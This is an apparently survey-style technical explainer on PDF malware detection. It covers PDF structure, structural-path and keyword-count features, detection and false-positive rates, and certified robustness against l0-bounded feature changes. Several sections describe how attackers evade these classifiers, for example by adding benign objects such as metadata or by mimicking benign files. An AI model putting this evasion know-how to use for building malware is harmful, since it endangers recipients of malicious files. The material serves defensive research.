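# Adversarial robustness of PDF malware detectors: structural features and certified defences against l0 changes

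## What is inside a PDF file, and how does a detector judge it?

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is designed to make documents look the same on any computer. A PDF can also hold scripts, forms and other files, so criminals use it to deliver malware. Researchers and security companies have built detectors that separate malicious PDFs from benign ones. Many of these detectors examine a file's internal structure, meaning which objects it contains and how they link together. Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to recognise a malicious file even after someone has altered it to look harmless. Some detectors have a mathematical proof that they are robust to every alteration up to a stated size. A common measure of that size is the l0 distance, which is the number of entries that change in the detector's numerical description of the file.

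PDF has gained many features since Adobe published the first version in 1993. External links and automatic actions arrived in 1996 and JavaScript in 2000, according to the PDF Association's version history (2023). The current version, PDF 2.0, is an international standard published in 2017 and revised in 2020. A file may contain video, audio and interactive 3D models as well as text and images, according to the Library of Congress's *PDF 2.0, ISO 32000-2 (2017, 2020)*.

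### The four parts of a file

A simple PDF consists of a header, a body, a cross-reference table and a trailer, in that order. The harmless example below adapts a "Hello, World" file from O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. File Structure*. It has one page, and when the file opens, an action jumps to that page and fits it to the window. The dots stand for byte positions.

```
%PDF-1.7
1 0 obj
<< /Type /Catalog
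   /Pages 2 0 R
   /OpenAction << /S /GoTo /D [3 0 R /Fit] >>
>>
endobj
2 0 obj
<< /Type /Pages /Count 1 /Kids [3 0 R] >>
endobj
3 0 obj
<< /Type /Page
   /Parent 2 0 R
   /MediaBox [0 0 612 792]
   /Resources << /Font << /F0 5 0 R >> >>
   /Contents 4 0 R
>>
endobj
4 0 obj
<< /Length 44 >>
stream
BT /F0 36 Tf 50 700 Td (Hello, World!) Tj ET
endstream
endobj
5 0 obj
<< /Type /Font /Subtype /Type1 /BaseFont /Times-Italic >>
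endobj
xref
0 6
...
trailer
<< /Root 1 0 R /Size 6 >>
startxref
...
%%EOF
```

The header is the first line and gives the PDF version. The body runs from `1 0 obj` to the last `endobj` and contains the document. The cross-reference table starts at `xref` and has one 20-byte entry for each object, giving the object's position in the file. In the trailer, the `/Root` entry identifies the root object, and the number after `startxref` is the position of the table. A viewing program therefore begins at the end of the file, finds the table, looks up the root object and follows the references from there.

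Programs differ in how strictly they follow this routine. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that viewers parse only the objects listed in the table, so a file can carry objects that no viewer loads. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes parsers that can also find objects by scanning the whole file. A detector and a viewer may therefore extract different objects from the same file.

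A PDF is also easy to add to, because software can save a change by appending a new body section, table and trailer without changing the original bytes. The PDF Association's *Glossary of PDF terms* gives the example of a reviewer's comments on a digitally signed document, where rewriting the file would invalidate the signature. Since version 1.5, from 2003, a file can also pack many objects into one compressed block, which a detector has to unpack before it can examine the structure inside.

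### Objects and the tree they form

The simplest objects are numbers, true/false values, the null value and strings of text. A name, such as `/Type`, is a label that starts with a slash. An array is an ordered list in square brackets. A dictionary, written between `<<` and `>>`, pairs keys with values. Each key is a name, and each value can be any type of object, including another dictionary. A stream is a dictionary followed by a run of bytes, which are often compressed. Object 4 in the example is a stream whose bytes are the instructions for drawing the words on the page.

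The line `3 0 obj` identifies the page by an object number (3) and a generation number (0), which may rise when later updates reuse the object number. Any other object can point to the page with the indirect reference `3 0 R`. In this example, the opening action has no identifier because it is defined directly inside object 1.

The root object is a dictionary of the type Catalog. In the example, it has three keys, `/Type`, `/Pages` and `/OpenAction`. `/Type` holds only a name. `/Pages` leads to object 2, which has a type, a page count and a `/Kids` key that leads to the page. The page has a size, resources (including the font) and a contents stream, which has a `/Length` key. `/OpenAction` leads to the action, where `/S` gives the kind of action and `/D` its destination. The sequence of keys from the root to an object, such as `/Pages/Kids/Contents/Length`, is that object's structural path,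 and many detectors use these paths as features.

These links form a graph with loops. The page's `/Parent` entry points back to object 2, so a program that followed every reference would never finish. The page also has two routes from the root, `/Pages/Kids` and `/OpenAction/D`. Chen and colleagues explain that the parser turns the graph into a tree by keeping the shortest path to each object. This rule removes the `/Parent` loop, since object 2 is only one step from the root. It does not determine the page's place in the tree, because both routes are two names long, so the result depends on the order in which the program follows the references. Real files contain both kinds of path. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) lists `/OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet`, which reaches a page's resources through the opening action, among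 the paths found in benign files.

### How a PDF can do harm

The action in the example is a GoTo action, which jumps to a given page and zoom level, according to Adobe's *Actions and Destinations*. The same entry in the Catalog can instead hold a JavaScript action, whose script runs when the file opens. Šrndić and Laskov illustrate this with a file whose script only displays a greeting. A malicious script typically exploits a bug in the viewer to run code that the viewer should not allow.

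Scripts are the most common means of attack. Maiorca and colleagues list 27 flaws in Adobe Reader from 2008 to 2018 that had working attacks. Fifteen of the attacks relied on JavaScript and seven on Flash content, which PDF 2.0 no longer supports. The remaining five used an embedded file, such as a malformed image or font that the viewer failed to decode safely, or a program that the PDF launched directly.

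A PDF can cause harm without exploiting a software flaw, by linking to a fraudulent website and relying on the victim to click. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes PDFs as the most common malicious attachment in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. A fraudulent link has the same structure as an honest one, so a detector that examines only structure has little evidence to distinguish them.

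JavaScript, forms, embedded files and opening actions also occur in benign documents, so none of them alone proves harm. How the objects link together can be more informative. Liu and colleagues observe that a malicious script usually sits in a separate stream that the Catalog refers to, while a benign document may have a short script written as plain text inside the Catalog.

### Reading a file or running it

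Static analysis examines a file without executing any of it. Dynamic analysis opens the file, or runs its scripts, in a sandbox (an isolated environment in which malware can do no damage) and monitors what happens. This is a great advantage because attackers often scramble their code so thoroughly that its purpose becomes visible only when it runs. However, dynamic analysis takes time and special equipment. When Šrndić and Laskov compared the tools of 2013, one sandbox needed seconds per file, and tools that ran only the JavaScript needed hundreds of milliseconds. Eight of the ten learning-based detectors from 2008 to 2016 in the survey by Maiorca and colleagues are static.

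Structural detectors are static, and they get around scrambled code by examining the objects around it instead. But they depend heavily on the parser. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which every parser failed to process hundreds of malicious samples correctly. Attackers often deform a file to trigger a flaw, and the attack may still work in the viewer even though the detector's parser fails and extracts no features.

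### Training and scoring a classifier

Almost all detectors in this field are classifiers, programs that label each file malicious or benign using a rule that a learning algorithm derived from examples. The detector first converts each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Real detectors use thousands of structural paths, but suppose one used only `/OpenAction/JS`, `/OpenAction/D` and `/Pages/Count`, and wrote 1 for each path that is present and 0 for each that is absent. The example file would become (0, 1, 1). Replacing its jump with a JavaScript action would change the vector to (1, 0, 1), which is at an l0 distance of 2 from the original.

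Maiorca and colleagues write the process as two functions. The first, φ, maps a file *z* to its vector *x* = φ(*z*). The second, *f*, gives the vector a score, and the detector classifies the file as malicious if *f*(*x*) ≥ 0. During training, the algorithm uses many correctly labelled vectors to adjust *f* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test *f* on labelled files not used in training.

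The detection rate is the share of malicious test files that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Both rates should be reported together, because lowering the threshold for flagging a file raises both. In the survey, Hidost, which grew out of Šrndić and Laskov's work, has a detection rate of 99.73% and a false positive rate of 0.06%. PJScan, a 2011 detector that analysed JavaScript, has a detection rate of 71.94% and a false positive rate of 16.35%. Maiorca and colleagues caution against treating such figures as a ranking, since each team used different files.

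Even a small false positive rate matters, because most PDFs are benign. If a mail server received a million benign PDFs and a thousand malicious ones, a detector with Hidost's rates would catch about 997 of the malicious files but also block 600 harmless ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, does not reveal this problem. A program that called every file benign would catch no malware but still be 99.9% accurate on the same mail.

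All these figures also depend on how closely the test files resemble the training files. Liu and colleagues report 99.93% accuracy for their most robust classifier on a baseline dataset and 96.62% on an extended one. Šrndić and Laskov ran their detector for ten weeks, retraining it weekly. It beat the best antivirus engine on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in seven of those weeks, matched it in one, and did worse in the two weeks when bursts of unfamiliar files arrived.

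### Evasion, and the difference between a test and a proof

New files that differ by chance are one difficulty for a detector, and deliberate evasion is another. In evasion, an attacker changes a malicious file so that the detector classifies it as benign while it still does harm. The attacker therefore cannot simply delete the objects on which the attack depends, but adding objects is usually much safer. Detectors with almost perfect test scores have turned out to be easy to fool in this way, and Chen and colleagues note that trivial changes have also been enough to get past commercial scanners. Ordinary test files reveal little about this weakness because the people who made them were mostly not trying to defeat the detector being tested.

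A detector's measured robust accuracy is the share of test files that it still classifies correctly under the particular attacks tried. If those attacks fool it on 10 of 100 malicious files, the figure is 90%. A more effective attack might fool it on 40 more, which would lower the figure to 50% even though the detector had not changed. There are too many possible changes to test them all. Chen and colleagues calculate that insertions under the `/Pages` branch alone could produce 2^1,195 different feature vectors, a number with 360 digits.

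A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the detector's verdict on a given file. The proof bounds the worst effect that any of these changes could have, without examining them one by one. Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 3.0, where anything below 0 counts as benign, and changing one feature can never lower the score by more than 0.8. Three changes can then lower the score by at most 2.4, whichever features the attacker picks, so the verdict cannot change. Four changes might lower it by 3.2, which would take it below 0, so the certificate covers only three changes, a limit called the certified radius. The file may still withstand four changes in practice, because the attacker may not find four features that each lower the score by the full 0.8, but this bound cannot prove it.

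Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists at a given limit. For the same files and the same limit, the true share that no attack can break lies between the two measures:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

A better attack can lower the right-hand figure, and a better proof method can raise the left-hand one. Only the left-hand figure is a guarantee. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if they stay within the limit.

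Certified accuracy for malware also means little without the false positive rate. Chen and colleagues compute certified accuracy over 3,416 test files, all malicious. A program that called every PDF malicious would score 100% on this test at any limit, but it would also block every legitimate document.

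## Which structural traces separate malicious from benign PDFs?

Malicious PDFs tend to contain scripts that run when the file opens, and to lack much of what an ordinary document has, such as metadata and readable text. Detectors mainly represent these differences either by recording which structural paths a file contains or by counting keywords and measuring properties such as file size or title length. Šrndić and Laskov introduced the path method, and Chen and colleagues later chose it for their certified detector because it limits how much an edit can change the feature vector.

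### From a file to a feature vector

Šrndić and Laskov parse the file with Poppler, an open-source PDF library that handles the format's many encodings and can unpack compressed objects. Their program then searches breadth first from the Catalog, the root object, visiting every object one step away before any object two steps away. Whenever it reaches a leaf (a number, a string, a name or another object with nothing inside it), it records the keys that led there. Array elements have no keys, so the pages of a long report share the same paths. The program therefore counts how often each path occurs, producing a "bag of paths".

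The program never enters the same object twice, which keeps the search finite. It goes through the keys of each dictionary in a fixed order, because the PDF standard prescribes none and two files with the same structure should produce the same paths. *Hidost* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2016) describes a successor to the 2013 detector and specifies that the order is alphabetical and that a reference to an object already visited counts as a leaf. Breadth-first search gives each object its shortest path, which Šrndić and Laskov assume is also the most meaningful one. Their only evidence for this was their experience that the resulting paths made sense.

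Alphabetical order settles the tie in the "Hello, World!" file above, whose page is two names from the root by either route. `/OpenAction` comes before `/Pages`, so the page and everything on it end up under `/OpenAction/D`. Applying the rules by hand gives these entries, among others:

| Path | Leaves at the end of it | Count | Binary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/Type` | the name Catalog | 1 | 1 |
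| `/OpenAction/S` | the name GoTo | 1 | 1 |
| `/OpenAction/D/MediaBox` | the four numbers of the page size | 4 | 1 |
| `/OpenAction/D/Contents/Length` | the length of the drawing instructions | 1 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Count` | the number of pages | 1 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids` | a reference to the page, already visited | 1 | 1 |
| `/OpenAction/JS` | none | 0 | 0 |
| `/Metadata` | none | 0 | 0 |

The 2013 detector uses the form in the last column. Šrndić and Laskov also tried raw counts and counts divided by the total number of paths in the file, but presence or absence gave slightly better detection.

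A feature vector needs a fixed list of paths, and the files in the study contained more than 9 million different ones. Software that writes PDFs can define its own names for fonts, images and other resources, and two thirds of the paths occurred in only one file. Šrndić and Laskov kept the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files. They ignored whether those files were malicious or benign, because choosing the paths that best separated the two classes would have fitted the detector too closely to one dataset and given attackers a short list of benign features to add.

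This cut comes from the 2013 study, although later papers often call it Hidost. Chen and colleagues, for example, call the 6,087 paths "Hidost features". Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two detectors in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, listing the 2013 detector with 6,087 binary features and the latest version of Hidost with 961.

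### Which paths point which way

To find out which paths mattered most, Šrndić and Laskov trained a linear classifier, which gives every path a weight and adds up the weights of the paths that are present. A large positive weight marks a path as typical of malicious files and a large negative one as typical of benign files. These are some of the paths at the two extremes:

| Path | What it leads to | Typical of |
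|---|---|---|
| `/Metadata` | information about the document | benign files |
| `/Pages/Count` | the number of pages | benign files |
| `/PageLayout` | how the viewer should arrange the pages | benign files |
| `/OpenAction/D` | the page to show on opening | benign files |
| `/OpenAction/JS` | a script that runs on opening | malicious files |
| `/Names/JavaScript` | scripts stored for the whole document | malicious files |
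| `/Names/EmbeddedFiles` | attached files | malicious files |
| `/AcroForm/XFA` | a form in Adobe's XML Forms Architecture | malicious files |

The malicious paths mostly show where attackers put their code. Scripts can sit in several places, and XFA forms are on the list because they can also launch code. The benign paths reflect features that attackers leave out. Šrndić and Laskov explain that malicious files seldom contain metadata, because their makers keep them small, and do not jump to a page on opening. Many are also badly formed, so they lack even `/Type` and `/Pages/Count`, which any proper document should have.

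A whole path is more informative than a single keyword. In the lists, `/OpenAction/D` is typical of benign files and `/OpenAction/JS` of malicious ones, so a detector that only searched for `/OpenAction` could not tell them apart. It is harder to explain why `/StructTreeRoot`, the top of the structure that describes a document's headings and paragraphs, is on the malicious list while `/StructTreeRoot/RoleMap`, one level below it, is on the benign list. A linear classifier can produce such pairs when it uses one weight to correct another, so interpreting each path separately is risky.

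### How well structure worked in 2012

Šrndić and Laskov tested the method on 658,763 files. Most came from VirusTotal, and about 90,000 benign ones came from Google searches. They labelled a VirusTotal file malicious if at least five antivirus engines flagged it and benign if none did. They discarded files with one to four detections because the labels were too uncertain. This was reasonable, but it removed many of the files that any detector would be most likely to misclassify.

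The researchers trained two kinds of classifier. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual paths. A support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and the study used a version that allows curved boundaries. The main laboratory test used 38,207 malicious files and the benign files from Google. They split the files into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every file.

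The SVM detected 99.88% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged ten benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.011%. The paper's introduction gives this rate as 0.0001%, apparently because a percent sign was added by mistake to the fraction 0.0001. The decision tree detected 99.73% with a false positive rate of 0.06%, the same figures that the survey by Maiorca and colleagues lists under Hidost. Both classifiers detected more malware than any of the 43 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, 30 of which missed at least 15% of the files. However, VirusTotal ran only the command-line versions of these engines, which could not observe a file's behaviour.

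Harder tests produced lower scores:

- With benign files that users had found suspicious enough to upload to VirusTotal, the SVM's false positive rate tripled to 0.034%.
- On malicious files collected about two months after the training files, its detection rate fell to 95.3%.
- When every file contained JavaScript, it detected all but eight of 30,157 malicious files but wrongly flagged 12 of 906 benign ones, or 1.3%. PJScan, which examines the scripts themselves, missed 8,462 of the same malicious files and raised one false alarm.

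Šrndić and Laskov attribute the false alarms in the JavaScript test to the small number of benign files available for training. Another likely reason is that benign files with scripts contain some of the paths that most strongly indicate malware.

The longest test covered ten weeks in 2012. Each week the researchers reselected the features, trained a new SVM on the previous four weeks of VirusTotal files, and tested it on the current week's files. The SVM did worse than the best antivirus engine in only two of the weeks, but over the whole period it detected 87.14% of the malicious files, compared with the engine's 92.81%. The SVM's false positive rate was 0.066%, six times the laboratory figure. Šrndić (2017), in *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, describes the test as a "simulated" deployment with results close to those of the best antivirus tools, which is a fairer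 summary than the week-by-week comparison.

Most of the gap came from one bad week at the start of October. Malicious uploads rose from about 2,000 to about 5,000 a week, and most of the new files fell into two groups. Within each group the bytes differed but the structure was identical, so every file had the same feature vector. The smaller group had 1,842 files, all with the same 99 paths, and the SVM classified them all as benign. The larger group had those 99 paths and 11 more, eight of them strong signs of malice, and the SVM classified it as malicious. These 11 features therefore determined the classification of thousands of files. After the smaller group was added to the training data, later versions of the detector recognised it. The other bad week occurred because the parser failed to open more than 900 of the files.

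### Hidost and the merging of equivalent paths

The 2013 features had a weakness because programs that write PDFs can invent names. One program may call a font `F1` and another `F42`, which creates two paths with the same meaning. Long documents often arrange pages in nested groups, so `/Pages/Kids/Resources` and `/Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources` also lead to the same kind of object. Worse, a path missing from the detector's list did not change the feature vector, so malicious content under an unusual name could be invisible to the detector.

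Hidost merges such paths before it selects the features. Its 19 rules for PDF replace invented names with a placeholder and remove repeated steps, so both paths above become `/Pages/Resources`. In a rerun of the ten-week test, merging reduced the average number of features per training round from 10,412.5 to 1,237.4 and roughly halved the week-to-week turnover in the feature list. Without merging, almost a fifth of the features disappeared in a single week. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that the rules still miss some paths, including those with arbitrary names directly under the Catalog.

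Hidost detected more malicious files over the ten weeks than any antivirus engine on VirusTotal, even though the engines had extra time to update before the researchers collected their results. Šrndić and Laskov got virtually identical results when they trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each file, on the original 2013 features, so the merging was not the reason for Hidost's success. The random forest also did much better than the SVM in the bad week of October, which shows that the 99 paths contained enough information to catch the smaller group and that the SVM failed to use it.

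Hidost can also record the values at the end of a path. If `/Pages/Count` leads to the number 12, the feature becomes 12 instead of 1, and if a path leads to several numbers, Hidost takes their median. Recording values made no significant difference for PDFs, but it cut false positives by up to half for Flash files, Hidost's other format. Šrndić and Laskov suggest that malicious PDFs differ from benign ones in the paths they contain, while malicious Flash files mostly have ordinary paths with unusual values.

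### Detectors that count

The best-known alternative to structural paths is PDFrate, from Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*. It does not build a tree at all. Instead, it searches the raw bytes for patterns and computes 202 features from the matches. Examples include:

- the number of `/Font`, `/JavaScript` and `/JS` markers
- the difference between the numbers of "stream" and "endstream" markers, which should be zero in a well-formed file
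- the total number of pixels in all the images
- the length of the title and of the name of the program that produced the file
- the ratio of pages to file size.

Smutz and Stavrou chose pattern matching because full parsers often fail on malformed files. It always returns something, though the numbers are sometimes wrong. An updated file, for instance, may still contain old copies of its objects, which inflate the count. The method also works on encrypted files, because PDF encrypts each object separately and leaves the structure readable. However, it does not unpack compressed objects, so it cannot count markers inside them.

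They trained a random forest on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and tested it on 100,000 files, almost all from about six days of traffic on a university network. Only 297 of the test files were malicious, which is much closer to everyday conditions than an even split. At the normal threshold, the detector caught all 297 but flagged 243 benign files, so 45% of its alarms were false. At a stricter threshold, it caught 277 and flagged 21 benign files.

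The most important feature was the number of fonts, followed by the number of `/JavaScript` markers. But when Smutz and Stavrou removed the six most important features, the detector's error on the Contagio files rose only from 0.14% to 0.29%. Many of the 202 features evidently carry overlapping information, because a file with little content has few fonts, images and objects, and a short title.

Counts make it hard to prove that a detector is robust. Suppose a detector lowers a file's malice score by 0.01 for each font. A thousand extra fonts would lower it by 10, and ten thousand by 100. If the detector recorded only whether the file has a font, and lowered the score by 0.8 if it does, extra fonts could lower the score by at most 0.8, and would change nothing if the file already had one.

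Chen and colleagues point out that inserting pages from a benign document can push PDFrate's page count as high as the largest number the software can store, and raise many other counts with it. With their binary paths, inserting anything under `/Pages` changes at most 1,195 features, each from 0 to 1. That is still a large change, but it is bounded, and a proof of robustness requires a bound. Unbounded counts are less of a problem for a random forest, because each tree only checks whether a count is above some threshold, but a count that can grow freely can pass every threshold. Hidost's numeric version has the same problem, since `/Pages/Count` can hold any number.

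Counts can also become binary features. Tong and colleagues did this with the 135 publicly documented PDFrate features, setting each to 0 if its value was zero and 1 otherwise. The binary font count therefore can't distinguish a file with one font from a file with fifty.

### The detectors of 2026

Most of the results so far come from files that are more than a decade old. *RIT-PDFMal-2026* (Alani and Damiani, 2026) presents a newer collection of 24,337 files. The 11,102 malicious files reached VirusTotal between 2017 and 2025, and the 13,235 benign files came from a web crawler that selected files of similar size. The 42 features are keyword counts and simple measurements such as the number of pages, following PDFrate's approach rather than the path method.

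The researchers trained five classifiers on three quarters of the files and tested them on the rest. The best was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. It reached 99.49% accuracy, with a false positive rate of 0.18%, and missed 0.9% of the malicious files. The weakest, a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes, wrongly flagged 68% of the benign files, so performance depends on the classifier as well as the features.

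The most informative features resemble those of 2012. The number of `/JavaScript` markers ranked first, then whether the file contains at least 50 characters of text, then file size. Small files with scripts and no text looked malicious. XFA forms were again among the ten most informative features, as were web links, which Alani and Damiani connect with PDFs that lead the victim to further malicious downloads. In some malicious files, the stated page count was zero or the stated PDF version was 5, which does not exist.

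The count for "Acroform" is zero in all 24,337 files, although XFA forms normally sit under the key `/AcroForm`. The extraction tool probably missed that key, which is a reason for caution about its other counts.

A larger problem is duplication. *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (Jaiswal and Granmo, 2026) reports 8,966 duplicate samples in the collection. Removing them left 13,149 benign files but only 2,222 malicious ones, so four fifths of the malicious samples had been copies. When a random split puts one copy in the training set and another in the test set, a classifier can label the test copy correctly by memorising the training copy. XGBoost scored 97.37% after the duplicates were removed, but Jaiswal and Granmo also balanced the training data differently, so the duplicates may not account for the whole drop from 99.49%.

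Their own detector is a Tsetlin machine, which learns rules that people can read. Each rule, or clause, is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "contains JavaScript and does not contain text". Each clause that matches a file adds a vote for or against a class, and the machine picks the class with the most votes. Because the machine needs binary inputs, the researchers divided each feature's values into up to 15 ranges before training 250 clauses.

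The Tsetlin machine had the highest accuracy of the seven classifiers compared, 98.02%. It wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign files and missed 7.0% of malicious ones. Judging from its averages, XGBoost wrongly flagged about 2.5% of benign files but missed only about 3% of malicious ones. The Tsetlin machine was more accurate overall mainly because the test had six benign files for every malicious one. Both false positive rates would be too high for a busy mail server.

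Readable rules do not guarantee sound reasons. For one benign file that Jaiswal and Granmo examined, the most influential feature was whether the file was encrypted. That feature had no importance in Alani and Damiani's analysis of XGBoost on the same collection. When many features overlap, different classifiers can reach similar accuracy by relying on different ones.

Other recent work tries to capture how a document's parts relate to each other. *PDFInspect* (2026) combines metadata and content with graph measurements, on the grounds that most detectors treat each feature in isolation. Liu and colleagues build a graph of the references between objects.

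### Correlates of malice

None of the benign traces prevents a PDF from doing harm. A script runs the same way whether or not the file has metadata, and a flaw in the viewer does not depend on how many fonts the document uses. Šrndić and Laskov call the structural difference a "side-effect" of malicious content and were surprised that it separated the two classes so well. It does so because attackers often generate files automatically, keep them small, and include only what the attack needs.

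Not all attackers share these habits. In a technical report with the same title and year as their paper, Smutz and Stavrou describe two malicious files that exploit the same flaw. One, from ordinary web traffic, is 2 KB long and contains almost nothing except the attack. The other, from an email to a chosen victim, is 4 MB long and has text and fonts that the attack does not need, probably because its author started from a benign document. PDFrate detected both, but all the trees in its random forest classified the small file as malicious, compared with 84.4% for the large one.

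Some malicious traces are more closely tied to the harm. Tong and colleagues call such features "conserved", meaning that an attacker cannot change one by itself without breaking the malicious function. They also found that standard statistical methods do not identify conserved features. A classifier learns which features occur together with the label "malicious", but the training data does not show which of them the attack needs.

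An attacker can therefore leave the working parts of a file alone and add the benign traces it lacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov simulated this by copying all the features of the most benign-looking file into the vectors of 5,000 malicious ones. The SVM with the curved boundary seemed almost immune and missed only 30 of them, up from 28. Three years later they retracted that result because their code had mistakenly chosen the most benign-looking file from the malicious set. When they repeated the test with a benign file, the SVM's accuracy fell to 50%.

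## Why count changed features when modelling an attack?

An attacker who can copy every feature of a benign file can defeat a detector that relies on those features, as the corrected 2013 simulation showed. A proof of robustness therefore has to assume a limit on how much the attacker can change. For feature vectors of zeros and ones, the simplest limit is on the number of features changed.

### Six features and one inserted object

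The l0 distance between two feature vectors *x* and *x′* is the number of positions at which they differ:

l0(*x*, *x′*) = |{ *i* : *xᵢ* ≠ *x′ᵢ* }|

Suppose a detector uses six structural paths, and a malicious file has a script that runs on opening but no metadata. Adding one metadata object changes the vector like this:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `/Type` | 1 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Count` | 1 | 1 |
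| `/OpenAction/S` | 1 | 1 |
| `/OpenAction/JS` | 1 | 1 |
| `/Metadata/Type` | 0 | 1 |
| `/Metadata/Length` | 0 | 1 |

The l0 distance is 2, although the file gained only one object. A metadata object also has a `/Subtype` entry, but this doesn't add to the distance because none of the six features records it.

A limit on the distance defines the set of vectors that a certificate has to cover. With six features and a limit of 2, the set contains 22 of the 64 possible vectors: the original, 6 that differ from it in one place and 15 that differ in two. With the 3,514 features that Chen and colleagues used, a limit of 2 allows about 6.2 million vectors and a limit of 4 allows about 6.3 trillion.

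The l1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes, is also 2 in this example. The two distances always agree on features that are 0 or 1, but they can differ on counts. If a detector counts fonts, going from 1 font to 51 is an l0 distance of 1 and an l1 distance of 50. An l0 limit would not cap that count, so studies of detectors that count keywords tend to use l1. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) let their simulated attacker add up to 50 keywords per PDF in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) uses l1 to score a detector by the average number of keywords an attacker must add before a malicious file passes as benign.

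### Why the limits used for images do not fit

Most work on robustness proofs has dealt with continuous inputs such as images, according to *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023). These proofs usually limit the attacker to a small shift in many numbers at once. The shift can be measured by the l2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between two vectors, or the l∞ distance, which is the largest change in any one entry. Chen and colleagues quote an l∞ limit of 8/255 for small photographs. This lets every colour value shift by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and a person would still see the same picture.

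Neither the l∞ nor the l2 distance helps when each feature is 0 or 1. An l∞ limit below 1 allows no change, and a limit of 1 allows the attacker to change every feature. The l2 distance is the square root of the l0 distance, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting the number of changed features.

Malware attackers also lack the usual reason for keeping a change small. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a spam message that carries a bank's logo. The spammer can alter the logo only slightly to confuse a filter, because the recipient must still believe it. The victim of malware never looks at the program's bytes, so a heavily altered program is as useful to the attacker as a lightly altered one. The paper covers Windows programs. The victim of a malicious PDF may well look at its pages, but much of the file's structure,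 including the metadata, does not appear on them.

Some attackers have to make their files look plausible, since an analyst may inspect a suspicious file by hand. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) includes plausibility among the conditions for a realistic attack for this reason. This condition restricts what the file may look like, but not how many features may differ from the original.

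The usual argument for a numerical limit on changes is that changes take effort. Biggio and colleagues write that the distance between the original and modified sample should reflect the attacker's work. Huang and colleagues point out that many attacks make small edits in repeated rounds, so the distance grows roughly in line with the number of rounds. Gimenez and colleagues reject this argument for malware and define the attacker by the kinds of edit available, regardless of how many edits are made. Their position is convincing at least for additions, because software can insert a thousand objects almost as easily as ten. An l0 limit is therefore better understood as the range over which a proof holds than as an estimate of what an attacker can do.

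Some limit on the attacker's changes is still hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues explain that attackers often imitate benign files, so without a limit the altered malicious vectors end up close to benign ones. A classifier trained to flag all these vectors also flags many harmless documents.

### Adding is easier than removing

Adding a feature and removing one count equally towards the l0 distance, but they are very different for an attacker. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that removing an embedded object from a PDF can easily corrupt the file, while the format's update mechanism makes it easy to insert new ones. They therefore required that no feature value decrease (*x* ≤ *x′*).

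Adding features is also easier than removing them in other kinds of malware. An Android app must declare the permissions it uses in its manifest file, and Li, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that deleting a declaration causes an error when the app runs. On Windows, standard tools can add sections to a program automatically. But removing an imported function requires the program's source code, which, as Gimenez and colleagues observe, a criminal who rents the malware may not have.

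Allowing only additions shrinks the set of vectors. In the six-feature example, only the two metadata features can still change, so a limit of 2 leaves 4 vectors instead of 22. This also removes some vectors that should not be in the set, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which lacks both `/OpenAction` features. That file has no script that runs on opening, and a plain one-page document could have the same vector. A detector certified for two changes in either direction would have to classify it as malicious. Additions-only models also suit monotone detectors, whose malice score never falls when a feature is added.

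Attackers can remove content from a PDF as well as insert it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, write that earlier studies "may mistakenly assume" that attackers can only insert. Their simulated attacker could delete, insert and replace parts of a PDF, and a sandbox checked whether each altered file still behaved maliciously. They reported evasive versions of all 500 malicious files they started from, against both PDFrate and the 2013 structural detector. Tong and colleagues later found that a programming error had given the structural detector the wrong feature vectors. With the error corrected, the detector still withstood the attack on only 16% of their test files.

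Few features are conserved, meaning that changing one alone would break the attack. Tong and colleagues found only 8 in the 2013 detector, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the binary version of PDFrate. Paths that lead to a script, such as `/OpenAction/JS`, are likely to be conserved, but `/Type` is not, since many malicious files lack it.

The additions-only model reflects a real risk in removing features, but it is inaccurate if it rules out every removal. A certificate for additions still holds for the changes it covers, but it gives no guarantee once an attacker removes even one feature, including one the attack never needed.

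### Feature space and file space

Feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and file space, which Pierazzi and colleagues call the problem space, is the set of real, working files. In image research, the features are often the pixels themselves, so anyone who can calculate a new set of pixels can save it as a picture. A PDF detector's mapping φ from files to vectors has no such simple inverse.

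Many files can share one vector, like the 1,842 files from October 2012 with the same 99 paths. Other vectors correspond to no working attack. Chen and colleagues give the example of a document-wide script that has a `/JS` entry but lacks the `/S` entry that identifies the action as JavaScript. A program can set the first feature to 1 and leave the second at 0, but the script would not run. When some features measure size, some combinations are impossible for any file. Tong and colleagues note that adding an object while changing nothing else cannot make a file smaller.
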